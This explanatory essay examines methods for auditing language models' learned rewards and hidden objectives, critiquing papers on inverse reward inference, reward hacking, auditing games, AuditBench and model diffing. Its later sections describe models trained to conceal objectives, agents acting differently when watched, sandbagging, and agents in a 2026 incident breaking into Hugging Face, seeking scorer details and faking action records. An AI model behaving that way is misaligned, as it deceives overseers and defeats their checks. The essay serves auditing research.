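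For pair i, let dᵢ be the features of the later version's answer minus those of the earlier version's, and let s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The posterior is then

P(θ | pairs) ∝ exp(−|θ|² / 2v) × s(αθ · d₁) × s(αθ · d₂) × …

where v is the variance of the prior and α is a fixed constant, like the β of a Boltzmann-rational agent. Because this posterior has no simple form, the researchers use variational inference, which searches for the bell curve closest to it, treating the weights as independent. They divide the pairs into five rounds, and each round's posterior becomes the prior for the next.

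The researchers tested the method on models they had trained themselves, so they knew the training reward. The models were three sizes of Pythia, two of SmolLM and two of Llama, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion weights. In the main task, the models continued passages from prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. The reward was the negative of a toxicity classifier's score, and each continuation was about 20 tokens long. Before training, between 12 and 26 per cent of the models' continuations on a set of risky prompts were toxic. After training, the rate was 2 per cent or below for most models. In a second task, the reward came from a publicly available model that scores helpfulness.

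| | Detoxification, Llama 1B | Detoxification, Llama 8B | Helpfulness, Llama 1B | Helpfulness, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the later version's answer scores higher | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1 for single texts | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The AUROC is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a random good text above a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of bad texts that the reward flags with the share of flagged texts that are bad. Recovery improved with model size for detoxification but hardly at all for helpfulness, which is a less clear-cut quality.

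The 75.2 per cent accuracy may partly reflect something other than toxicity. If at most 26 per cent of the earlier version's answers were toxic and none of the later version's were, a reward that could only tell toxic text from clean text would get those pairs right and guess half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of at most 63 per cent. The inferred reward may also be detecting finer degrees of toxicity, which the classifier scored too, or other traces of training, such as a change in style that nobody intended to reward, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

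The calibration figures are also hard to interpret. For the smaller Llama model on detoxification, the average squared error of the predicted pair probabilities is 0.053. But each wrongly ranked pair has a squared error of at least 0.25, so with an accuracy of 75.2 per cent the average should be at least 0.062. The mismatch may arise because the researchers rescale probabilities when they assess reliability, but in that case the accuracy and calibration figures describe different predictions.

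### Swapping the labels

If an auditor mixes up the two versions and labels every pair backwards, each dᵢ changes sign. Because s(αθ · (−dᵢ)) equals s(α(−θ) · dᵢ) and the prior gives θ and −θ the same probability, each θ gets the posterior probability that −θ would have had with the correct labels. The estimated reward changes sign, but the posterior is otherwise unchanged. Each later round would start from the mirror image of the correct prior and end at the mirror image of the correct posterior.

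Most of the checks would give the same results as before. The inferred reward would agree with the swapped labels exactly as often as the original agreed with the correct ones, and the posterior would be just as narrow. Only a comparison with outside knowledge would reveal the mistake. Measured against a toxicity classifier, for example, the AUROC for the smaller Llama model would fall from 0.83 to 0.17.

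So the sign of the inferred reward comes from the labels and the normative assumption that training moves a model towards higher reward. An auditor who has only the finished model can't compare it with an earlier version, and must get the sign from another source.

### Why the posterior always shrinks

*The Alignment Auditor* uses the narrowing of the posterior from one round to the next as its main evidence that ambiguity is falling. Narrowing doesn't show that the posterior is right, though. This is easiest to see with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on its peak and as sharply curved there. Precision is one divided by variance, and for a single weight each round changes it as follows:

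new precision = old precision + α² Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the fitted reward gives to the label of pair i. No term in the sum can be negative, whichever answer has the "preferred" label. Precision therefore never falls, even if the labels are random or no weighted sum of the features could describe the true reward.

Suppose a trained model always writes answers of about 100 words, while the earlier version wrote 50 words in half the pairs and 150 in the rest. The auditor's reward has one feature, length in units of 50 words, so d is +1 in half the pairs and −1 in the others. Let α and the prior variance both be 1. The two halves cancel, so the best-fitting weight is zero, every p is ½ and each pair adds ¼ to the precision. The variance falls from 1 to about 0.04 after 100 pairs and to about 0.02 after 200. The auditor therefore becomes more certain that length doesn't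 matter to the model, even though the model aims for 100 words every time.

In this formula, confusing pairs shrink the posterior faster than clear ones. A pair whose label the reward predicts with 95 per cent confidence adds 0.0475 to the precision, about a fifth of the 0.25 added by a pair it predicts with 50 per cent confidence.

The variational method in *The Alignment Auditor* has the same property. At its best fit, each weight's new precision equals the old precision plus an average of the same non-negative terms, taken over the new bell curve, so the posterior can't widen if the fitting has converged. The researchers say that a widening posterior would warn of conflicting evidence or a badly specified reward, but that warning can't appear in a converged fit.

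On the smaller Llama model, the posterior took up less volume after the five-round procedure than after a single round. The log-determinant of its covariance, which is lower when the volume is smaller, was −897 after five rounds and −196 after one. Accuracy on pairs was slightly lower after five rounds, at 75.2 per cent against 76.0, although the AUROC for single texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83. Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives all at once or in five parts, so splitting the data into rounds doesn't in itself resolve any ambiguity. If the single round used all the pairs, the difference in volume must come from the approximation or from the extra fitting steps. If it used only a fifth of them, the difference reflects the amount of data.

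The log-determinant is also misleading when models differ in size. It was lower for the larger Llama model, at −1,285, which the paper takes as a sign that rewards are easier to identify in larger models. But the larger model represents text with 4,096 numbers and the smaller one with 2,048. If the reward has one weight for each number, the typical variance of a weight is about 0.73 for the larger model and 0.65 for the smaller one, so the larger model's total is lower only because it includes twice as many weights.

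### Uncertainty about unfamiliar text

A distribution over rewards lets the auditor separate two kinds of uncertainty. Two answers may be hard to rank because they are about equally good, or because the plausible rewards rank them differently. Only the second kind means the auditor doesn't know the reward well enough. To test whether the method detects it, the researchers put irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how much the plausible rewards differed on the completions. The size of this difference identified the completions from prompts with the keywords with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average inferred reward and close to chance for the toxicity classifier's score.

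The disagreement about a text also had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the pairs used in the fitting. The formula for the variance nearly guarantees this correlation, though the paper takes it as confirmation that the model "is aware of its own uncertainty". With independent weights, the variance of a text's reward is the sum of each weight's variance times the square of the corresponding feature. The researchers had shifted and scaled the features so that the average text scores zero on all of them, so this sum is a weighted squared distance from the average text. Knowing that a text is unlike anything in the data is useful, but a simple distance measure might have flagged the marked completions just as well, and the comparison doesn't include one. The variance also wouldn't reveal a mistake about familiar text, such as the one in the example about length.

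### Training a new model on the inferred reward

The most demanding test of the inferred reward was training a model with it. The researchers fine-tuned the earlier version of Llama 1B on the average reward from the posterior, then checked whether it behaved like a model trained on the real toxicity classifier. The model trained with the first round's posterior learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained with the posteriors from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as that of the model trained on the classifier.

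The fragments are probably another effect of the cancellation. Both versions of Llama write fluent English, so the pairs contain little evidence that fluency should be rewarded, and the reward provides little information about the quality of text that neither version would write. The retraining penalizes straying from the earlier version, which should keep the text fluent, but the penalty wasn't enough to make up for the first reward's errors. Without the original model, the recovered reward would miss much of what makes the finished model's answers good.

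Even if a model retrained on the recovered reward behaves like the original, a different reward could have produced the same behaviour. For example, a reward that also favours an unintended change of style might reduce toxicity just as well as one that doesn't.

### When a better classifier is a worse reward

Pairs in which both answers are harmless provide little information about toxicity. In *Learning from Failures* (2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues therefore concentrate on the pairs that the current reward gets wrong or nearly ties, which they call failures. Their method, failure-aware IRL, adds two scores. One is trained on all the pairs, and the other is trained only on failures and has to separate the two answers by a wider margin. The extra weight on failures starts high and declines, so that the method corrects clear mistakes first and doesn't fit noise later.

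They tested it on four small models, with 135 million to 410 million weights, which they had trained against a known toxicity classifier. Each model supplied 20,000 pairs. The method can find failures by using the classifier's labels or, without labels, by looking for small margins between the scores. They checked how well each inferred reward sorted texts and measured its distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and added constants. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, 2 is the exact reverse of the true reward, and two unrelated sets of bell-shaped scores would be about 1.4 apart.

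| Method, on Pythia with 410 million weights | F1 | AUROC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, standard | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy, standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from small margins | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
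| Maximum entropy, failures found from small margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The method in the bottom row is the best at sorting texts but the second worst at recovering the reward. Patel and colleagues write that the version that needs no labels has the smallest distance from the true reward, but their table shows the two versions without labels at the largest distances. The methods that moved closer to the true reward used labels from the classifier they were meant to recover, and an auditor of an unknown model wouldn't have those labels.

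A wider margin may explain the conflict. Sorting texts into two groups needs only a cut-off, and a wider margin makes the cut-off sharper by pushing apart texts with nearly equal scores. But if the true reward gives two harmless answers almost the same score, pushing them apart makes the inferred reward less accurate.

Patel and colleagues also prove that the failure constraints always shrink the set of rewards that fit. Their result for the maximum-margin version is weaker than it sounds. Doubling every weight doubles every margin, so any reward that satisfies the original constraints will satisfy the stricter ones once its weights are scaled up enough. The theorem therefore excludes only versions of a reward whose weights are too small, and every ranking that fit before still fits.

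Retraining on the failure-aware reward did make the model less toxic. It wrote toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent after retraining on the standard inferred reward and 4 per cent after retraining on the classifier itself. On 10,000 human-labelled comments, the maximum-entropy version that finds failures from small margins classified 82.5 per cent correctly, compared with 77.0 per cent for standard maximum-entropy IRL. A developer who wants a less toxic model therefore has good reason to use the failure-aware method, but an auditor who wants to know exactly what the training rewarded would do better with one of the rewards that classify text less accurately.

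All the methods did worse when few of the pairs contained both a toxic answer and a clean one, and failure-aware IRL could then do worse than the standard methods. Emphasizing difficult pairs can't recover a priority that the pairs don't test.

### Looking for reward hacking in a recovered reward

Beigi and colleagues want to find out whether a model learned reward hacking, such as writing long answers because the reward model scores length as if it were quality. They first checked that their method recovers a known reward. They trained versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on five existing reward models, then tried to reconstruct each reward from the answers, using four from the version before this training for every one from the finished model.

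The reconstructed rewards ranked answers much as the originals did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives the correlation as at least 0.89 for all five.) They agreed with the originals about which of two answers was better in 84 to 88 per cent of cases. They also shared 89 to 93 per cent of the answers in their top tenth with the originals, which matters because a model that exploits its reward will write answers of that kind. In one test, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000 and improved little with more data.

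Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the new models' answers to the originals' 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains a model on the pairs without building a separate reward, came slightly closer in one comparison, reaching 49.6 per cent against 48.1 for the reconstructed reward. Copying the behaviour therefore doesn't require recovering the reward, but Beigi and colleagues recover it so that they can analyse it.

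To do this they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last step of their reward network is a weighted sum, so each answer's score splits into one contribution per feature. They then collect a few hundred answers known to exploit the reward, and look for features that raise the score on these answers by at least two standard deviations more than usual. For a model with a bias towards length, the method picked out 22 features. GPT-4o summarised eight of them as wordy elaboration, six as restatement, five as needless caveats and three as padding with lists.

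The combined contribution of such features identified exploitative answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three types of reward hacking, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward's score. Simple rules designed for one type, such as measuring length, did well on that type (0.79) and worse on the others. Retraining after removing or penalising the features also changed behaviour. A model that had refused too many requests went from refusing 23.4 per cent of harmless ones to as little as 8.2 per cent, while refusing harmful ones at least as often.

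The recovered reward reproduces the proxy's merits and mistakes together, so it doesn't show which features are flaws. The information about what people wanted comes from the few hundred examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them "presupposes some prior knowledge of what hacking looks like". An auditor looking for a hidden priority that nobody has thought of would have no such examples. The auditor could still read the whole dictionary of features, which most recovered rewards don't allow, but would have to judge each feature unaided.

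### Objectives in plain language

Readers can learn little from weights on thousands of internal features. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin instead describe the reward as a weighted list of phrases, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Their method, Obj-Disco, requires more access than the others because it uses checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals throughout training) and the scores the reward gave to the model's answers. It therefore explains a reward the auditor can query rather than inferring a hidden one from behaviour.

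The list of objectives starts empty. At each step, Obj-Disco finds the prompts where the current list predicts the reward worst. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint and suggests objectives that might explain the change. Other language models score the answers on each suggested objective, and the method picks the one that would reduce the prediction error most. It adds this objective to the list only if different judges, given its description, score answers consistently and the trained model's average score on it follows a regular trend during training.

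Chen and colleagues first tested the method on rewards they had built from three known objectives, then on publicly available reward models. They trained a new model on the discovered list and divided its average score under the true reward by that of a model trained on the true reward. The ratio was consistently above 90 per cent, which other methods didn't achieve.

This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the division doesn't subtract the untrained model's score. If the untrained model averaged 0.80 and training on the true reward brought it to 0.88, a list that didn't improve the model at all would still get 91 per cent. The measure also compares average rewards, not the objectives themselves, so a list could score well if it named something that only tends to accompany the real objective.

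In a case study closer to the search for hidden priorities, Chen and colleagues trained a model on a public reward model meant to favour helpful answers, then ran Obj-Disco 34 times. In 58.8 per cent of the runs, Obj-Disco listed an objective that a language model judged to be misaligned, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Asking a language model to suggest all the objectives in a single request never produced a misaligned one. In the run printed in the paper, permissiveness would be easy to overlook because its weight is 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice and 0.27 for length.

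If the runs are independent, an auditor who did three would have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing at least one such objective. But the percentage is based on how often a worrying phrase appeared, and true discoveries can't be separated from false alarms because nobody knew in advance what this reward model favoured. The known-objective tests had the opposite limitation, because they contained only what their designers had put there.

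The reward model in this case study appears to be the one that supplied the helpfulness scores for *The Alignment Auditor*. In that paper, the inferred reward ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly, and the researchers reported that the method had generalised to helpfulness. Readers could not have learned from those results that the same reward might favour answers about illegal acts. Someone would have had to guess this and then test it to find it from the weights.

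Some methods begin with a list of objectives and infer only how much each one matters. When Chen and colleagues gave their method 15 objectives chosen by hand, it found a misaligned one in 44.1 per cent of runs, compared with 23.5 per cent when it had three objectives. In 2025, Sonia Murthy and colleagues fitted cognitive models of value trade-offs to language models. The cognitive models also begin with a fixed set of values and estimate the weight of each. There is no true reward to compare these weights with, so they describe the language model's answers, and a priority outside the set can affect the results only by distorting the weights of the listed values.

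Chen and colleagues also tested their descriptions on people. Participants saw examples of how a model's answers had changed during training and chose the matching objective from four options. They were right 39.9 per cent of the time with examples that Obj-Disco selected and 25.5 per cent with random ones, where guessing would give 25 per cent. In a second study, participants saw an answer from the original model and picked the most similar answer from four other models. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6 per cent of the time, more often than any other. So the descriptions capture something real about the training, but in the first study people usually couldn't match an objective to the examples selected to illustrate it.

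## Looking for objectives that a model conceals

A model can pursue an objective openly but give a false explanation of it when asked. Inference from choices can handle this because it ignores what the model says. A model can also stop pursuing the objective whenever it believes it is being watched, which is much harder to handle. *The Alignment Auditor* and Obj-Disco don't show how well inference would work in either case, because their models weren't trained to hide anything.

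### An agent that behaves differently when watched

Suppose the route agent avoids cameras only on trips that it believes nobody is recording. Let o be 1 if the agent believes someone is observing it and 0 if it doesn't. Its reward is

m − 5(1 − o)c

When o is 1, the camera term disappears and only the stated reward, m, is left. The agent takes the faster route D, which has two cameras, if it believes someone is observing it, and the camera-free route E otherwise. If o is 1 on every trip in the log, the log is equally probable under this reward and the stated one. An auditor who assigns this conditional aversion a 10 per cent probability at the start will still assign it 10 per cent at the end, however long the log is, because the log contains no evidence about it, just as the data in Alice's problem contain none about the lava weight.

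Offering the agent better menus doesn't help, because it is still observed when it chooses. Reversing the reward doesn't help either. The reversed reward is −m + 5(1 − o)c, which reduces to −m when o is 1, so the agent picks the slowest route, as it would if its original objective were only to save time. An auditor who could query the agent's scores and set o to 0 would see the aversion immediately. Without that access, the auditor has to wait for the agent to misjudge whether it is being observed.

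Suppose the agent always takes its best option, and on one recorded trip in 100 it wrongly believes that nobody is watching. The auditor would need about 300 trips with routes D and E for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it take E at least once. If it took D on all 300, the probability of a conditional aversion would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But the auditor doesn't know how often the agent makes this mistake, and an agent that never makes it would also take D on all 300 trips.

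### Anthropic's auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to have an objective and conceal it. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained the model on documents that presented the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. At first the model readily disclosed its aim of getting high scores from reward models, so they also trained it never to give this reason.

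To check that they had planted a single objective and not 47 separate habits, the researchers tested the model on the five remaining errors and on new ones introduced only during testing. The model exploited these too. According to Anthropic's announcement of the same name (2025), nothing connects the 52 behaviours except that the model has learned that reward models score them all highly. The researchers' test is the kind that Amin and Singh recommend. A model with 47 separate habits and a model that seeks high scores would behave identically on the 47 trained errors but differently on the others. An auditor who ran IRL on the trained behaviours alone could fit them just as well with a separate weight for each as with a single objective.

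Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Only three could examine a sample of the training data. After an open investigation, the researchers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and list them all.

The three teams with training data succeeded. They found the small part of the data that described the errors, and could then read the list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. On the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find this data in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features it activated.

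The researchers later found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to that sentence, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor started from the odd behaviour itself. A search based on the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward models. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

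The fourth team failed even though the model's answers contained many oddities and the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. An oddity such as chocolate in a recipe doesn't suggest reward models, and a team that hasn't thought of reward models can't ask the model about them. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single experiment with four teams.

The researchers also questioned the model in roles other than the assistant. They had trained it to keep its secret as the assistant, and that training didn't fully carry over to other roles. Marks later said that one version of this technique was only marginally effective and another was much more effective.

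### Automated auditors and their success rates

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an automated auditor on the same game. The auditor was a language model that could chat with the target, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It won only 13 per cent of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. If the runs were independent, four of them would have a 43 per cent chance of including a correct answer. So either the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling sometimes discarded the right answer.

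A single game can't show which tools work in general. So Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models made from Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The stronger one, KTO, used examples of confessions to avoid as well as examples of good answers.

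The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Other ways of prompting, which it had to use unaided | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
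| Other ways of prompting, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Internal access, used to steer the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal access had mixed results. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty did worst because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

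The auditor did worst on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Across all the tools, it succeeded on these models 22.2 per cent of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, so these figures overstate how useful the findings would be to someone who has to act on them. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 of the models, at least some of which appear in the results.

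One planted behaviour resembles the route agent's conditional aversion. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this with chat alone, and no internal tool helped. A tool that had the model write in the user's role revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The users the model invented often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor knew which condition to test. It could then compare the model's answers to users from different companies, much as an auditor of the route agent would compare trips with o at 1 and with o at 0.

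None of the tools in AuditBench fitted a reward function to the model's choices or reversed one. The auditor also had no reward model to query, so it could not look for the lowest-scoring words, as Christian and colleagues did.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that comes closer to inverse inference. It compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model and amplifies the differences between their word probabilities. This can bring out words the fine-tuned model would otherwise almost never write. The method's developers also tested it on AuditBench.

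The connection is easiest to see if we treat each answer as a single choice. Write π₀ for the reference model, π_E for the fine-tuned one, and a for the strength of the amplification. A simple way to amplify the difference is to pick answers with probability proportional to

π_E(y | x) × (π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x))ᵃ

The last section showed that π_E is proportional to π₀ exp(R/κ) if R is the reward that explains the fine-tuning. Substituting this gives π₀ exp((1 + a)R/κ), the policy that the same reward would have produced with a smaller penalty, κ/(1 + a). The auditor can therefore see what stronger training on the inferred reward would have led to, without writing the reward down.

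Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a suspicious answer from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. An auditor would see it about once in 1,000 attempts. With a = 2, the answer's probability would rise to about 9 per cent, or about once in 11 attempts.

This works only if some trace of the behaviour appears under test conditions. If the fine-tuned model assigns every answer the same probability as the reference model does whenever it classifies its situation as a test, the ratio is always 1 and there is nothing to amplify. The same paper also describes a method that examines the difference between the two models' weights. That difference is the same however the model classifies its situation, although an auditor would still have to work out what it does.

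### Two motives for one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while attempting a set of hacking exercises. Someone who saw only the attack could explain it in at least two ways. The agents might have been trying to steal solutions to the exercises, or to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either goal would give them a reason to search Hugging Face's private data.

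In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to determine which motive mattered more. METR had the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, and used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for joining.

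| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two labels, so the labels alone don't separate the motives. When METR had the labelling model choose one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR calls the distinction "often ambiguous", because an agent could want other agents' records for reasons other than finding a solution.

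The circumstances also gave the agents reason to focus on the scorer. Many were already confident that their exercise had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one. They had also found a way to produce the required answers, but believed that the scorer would reject any answer obtained improperly. An agent in this position gains more from learning how the scorer checks its work than from stealing another answer.

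METR concluded only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer. It had no time to inspect the labels carefully, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. These problems matter more than the sample size, because with 100 agents chosen at random, chance would rarely shift a figure of 60 per cent by more than about 10 points. A labelling model that favoured one motive could shift it by much more.

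An experiment could have provided better evidence by letting an agent choose between searching a source that contained only solutions and one that contained only details of the scorer. Its choice would distinguish between the two motives, just as the choice between routes D and E distinguishes an agent that wants to save time from one that wants to avoid cameras. METR could not run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

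Some of the agents' choices do suggest that helping other agents was a further priority. Several ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give other agents useful information. Giving up a likely success to help others would be strong evidence of a preference for helping them. But many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, and one reasoned that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". Such an agent gives up very little, so its choice reveals little about how much it values helping others.

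### When a model recognises a test

The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were taking a test, and their beliefs about the scoring affected what they did. They thought the scorer would read the record of their actions to see how they got their answers. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with that record, and about 7 per cent succeeded in faking some entries, though METR found only small trials of this. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the improper answers, so that the newcomers' records would not show that they had.

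OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check that the models expected. Their behaviour therefore depended on a false belief about being observed, much as the route agent's behaviour depends on o and not on whether anyone is really watching. Recognising a test also gave the models a reason to cheat and to hide the cheating from the scorer, rather than to behave well, although METR found only a few weak signs that they were trying to deceive people.

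These figures don't show how much the agents' beliefs changed their behaviour, because METR didn't compare them with agents that expected no check. The 7 per cent figure may also be too low, since METR's search missed some cases and more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to detect.

Some models behave differently in tests to appear less capable than they are. Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). According to Sheshadri and colleagues, outside queries weren't enough to identify the underperforming models. A weak model and a capable one that is holding back may both score low, and their answers to outside queries may look the same.

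Internal evidence can help because an auditor may be able to change what the model believes about its situation. If the route agent's network represents o, the auditor could set it to 0 and offer routes D and E again. Tim Hua and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). But the false confessions in AuditBench show that changing a model's internal activity can create behaviour the model wouldn't otherwise have. If the route agent took E after the change, the auditor would still need to check that the change hadn't simply made it choose badly.

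A model's written reasoning can also reveal what its behaviour doesn't, as long as the model isn't disguising that reasoning. METR looked for agents that manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none, even though many wanted to alter the record of their actions. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, which would give its models less reason to disguise them. The lack of detected manipulation makes the labels for the agents' motives more credible, but those labels still depend on another model's interpretation of the reasoning.

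Training records provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves under observation. In Anthropic's game, only the winning teams had access to them. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped one another. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

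### Planted objectives and unplanned ones

Researchers can score an audit when they have planted the objective, because they know the right answer. But planting an objective may make it easier to find. Anthropic's model had been trained on many documents that described its objective explicitly. When the researchers gave it an empty prompt, 2.4 per cent of what it wrote revealed information about reward-model errors. Marks calls this purely an artefact of the training, and says the rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training text. An objective that arises by accident may have no such documents behind it, so a team with access to the training data might find nothing there.

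The same problem affects AuditBench. Its most successful tool, which had the model continue plain text, identified 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tool may have succeeded partly by getting the model to reproduce its training documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an unplanned objective may be more spread out.

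Planting can also make an objective harder to find. The researchers trained their models to resist questioning, and a model with an accidental objective might not resist it. In AuditBench, the average success rate for the same 14 behaviours ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent, depending on how the researchers had planted and protected them. Because the range is so wide, neither figure is a good estimate of how often an auditor would find an objective that nobody had planted.

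The Hugging Face agents are a more realistic case because OpenAI hadn't built the main model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The agents also discussed their aims freely in their reasoning. But nobody had recorded the right answer in advance, so METR's view that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer can't be marked right or wrong the way the answers of Anthropic's four teams could.
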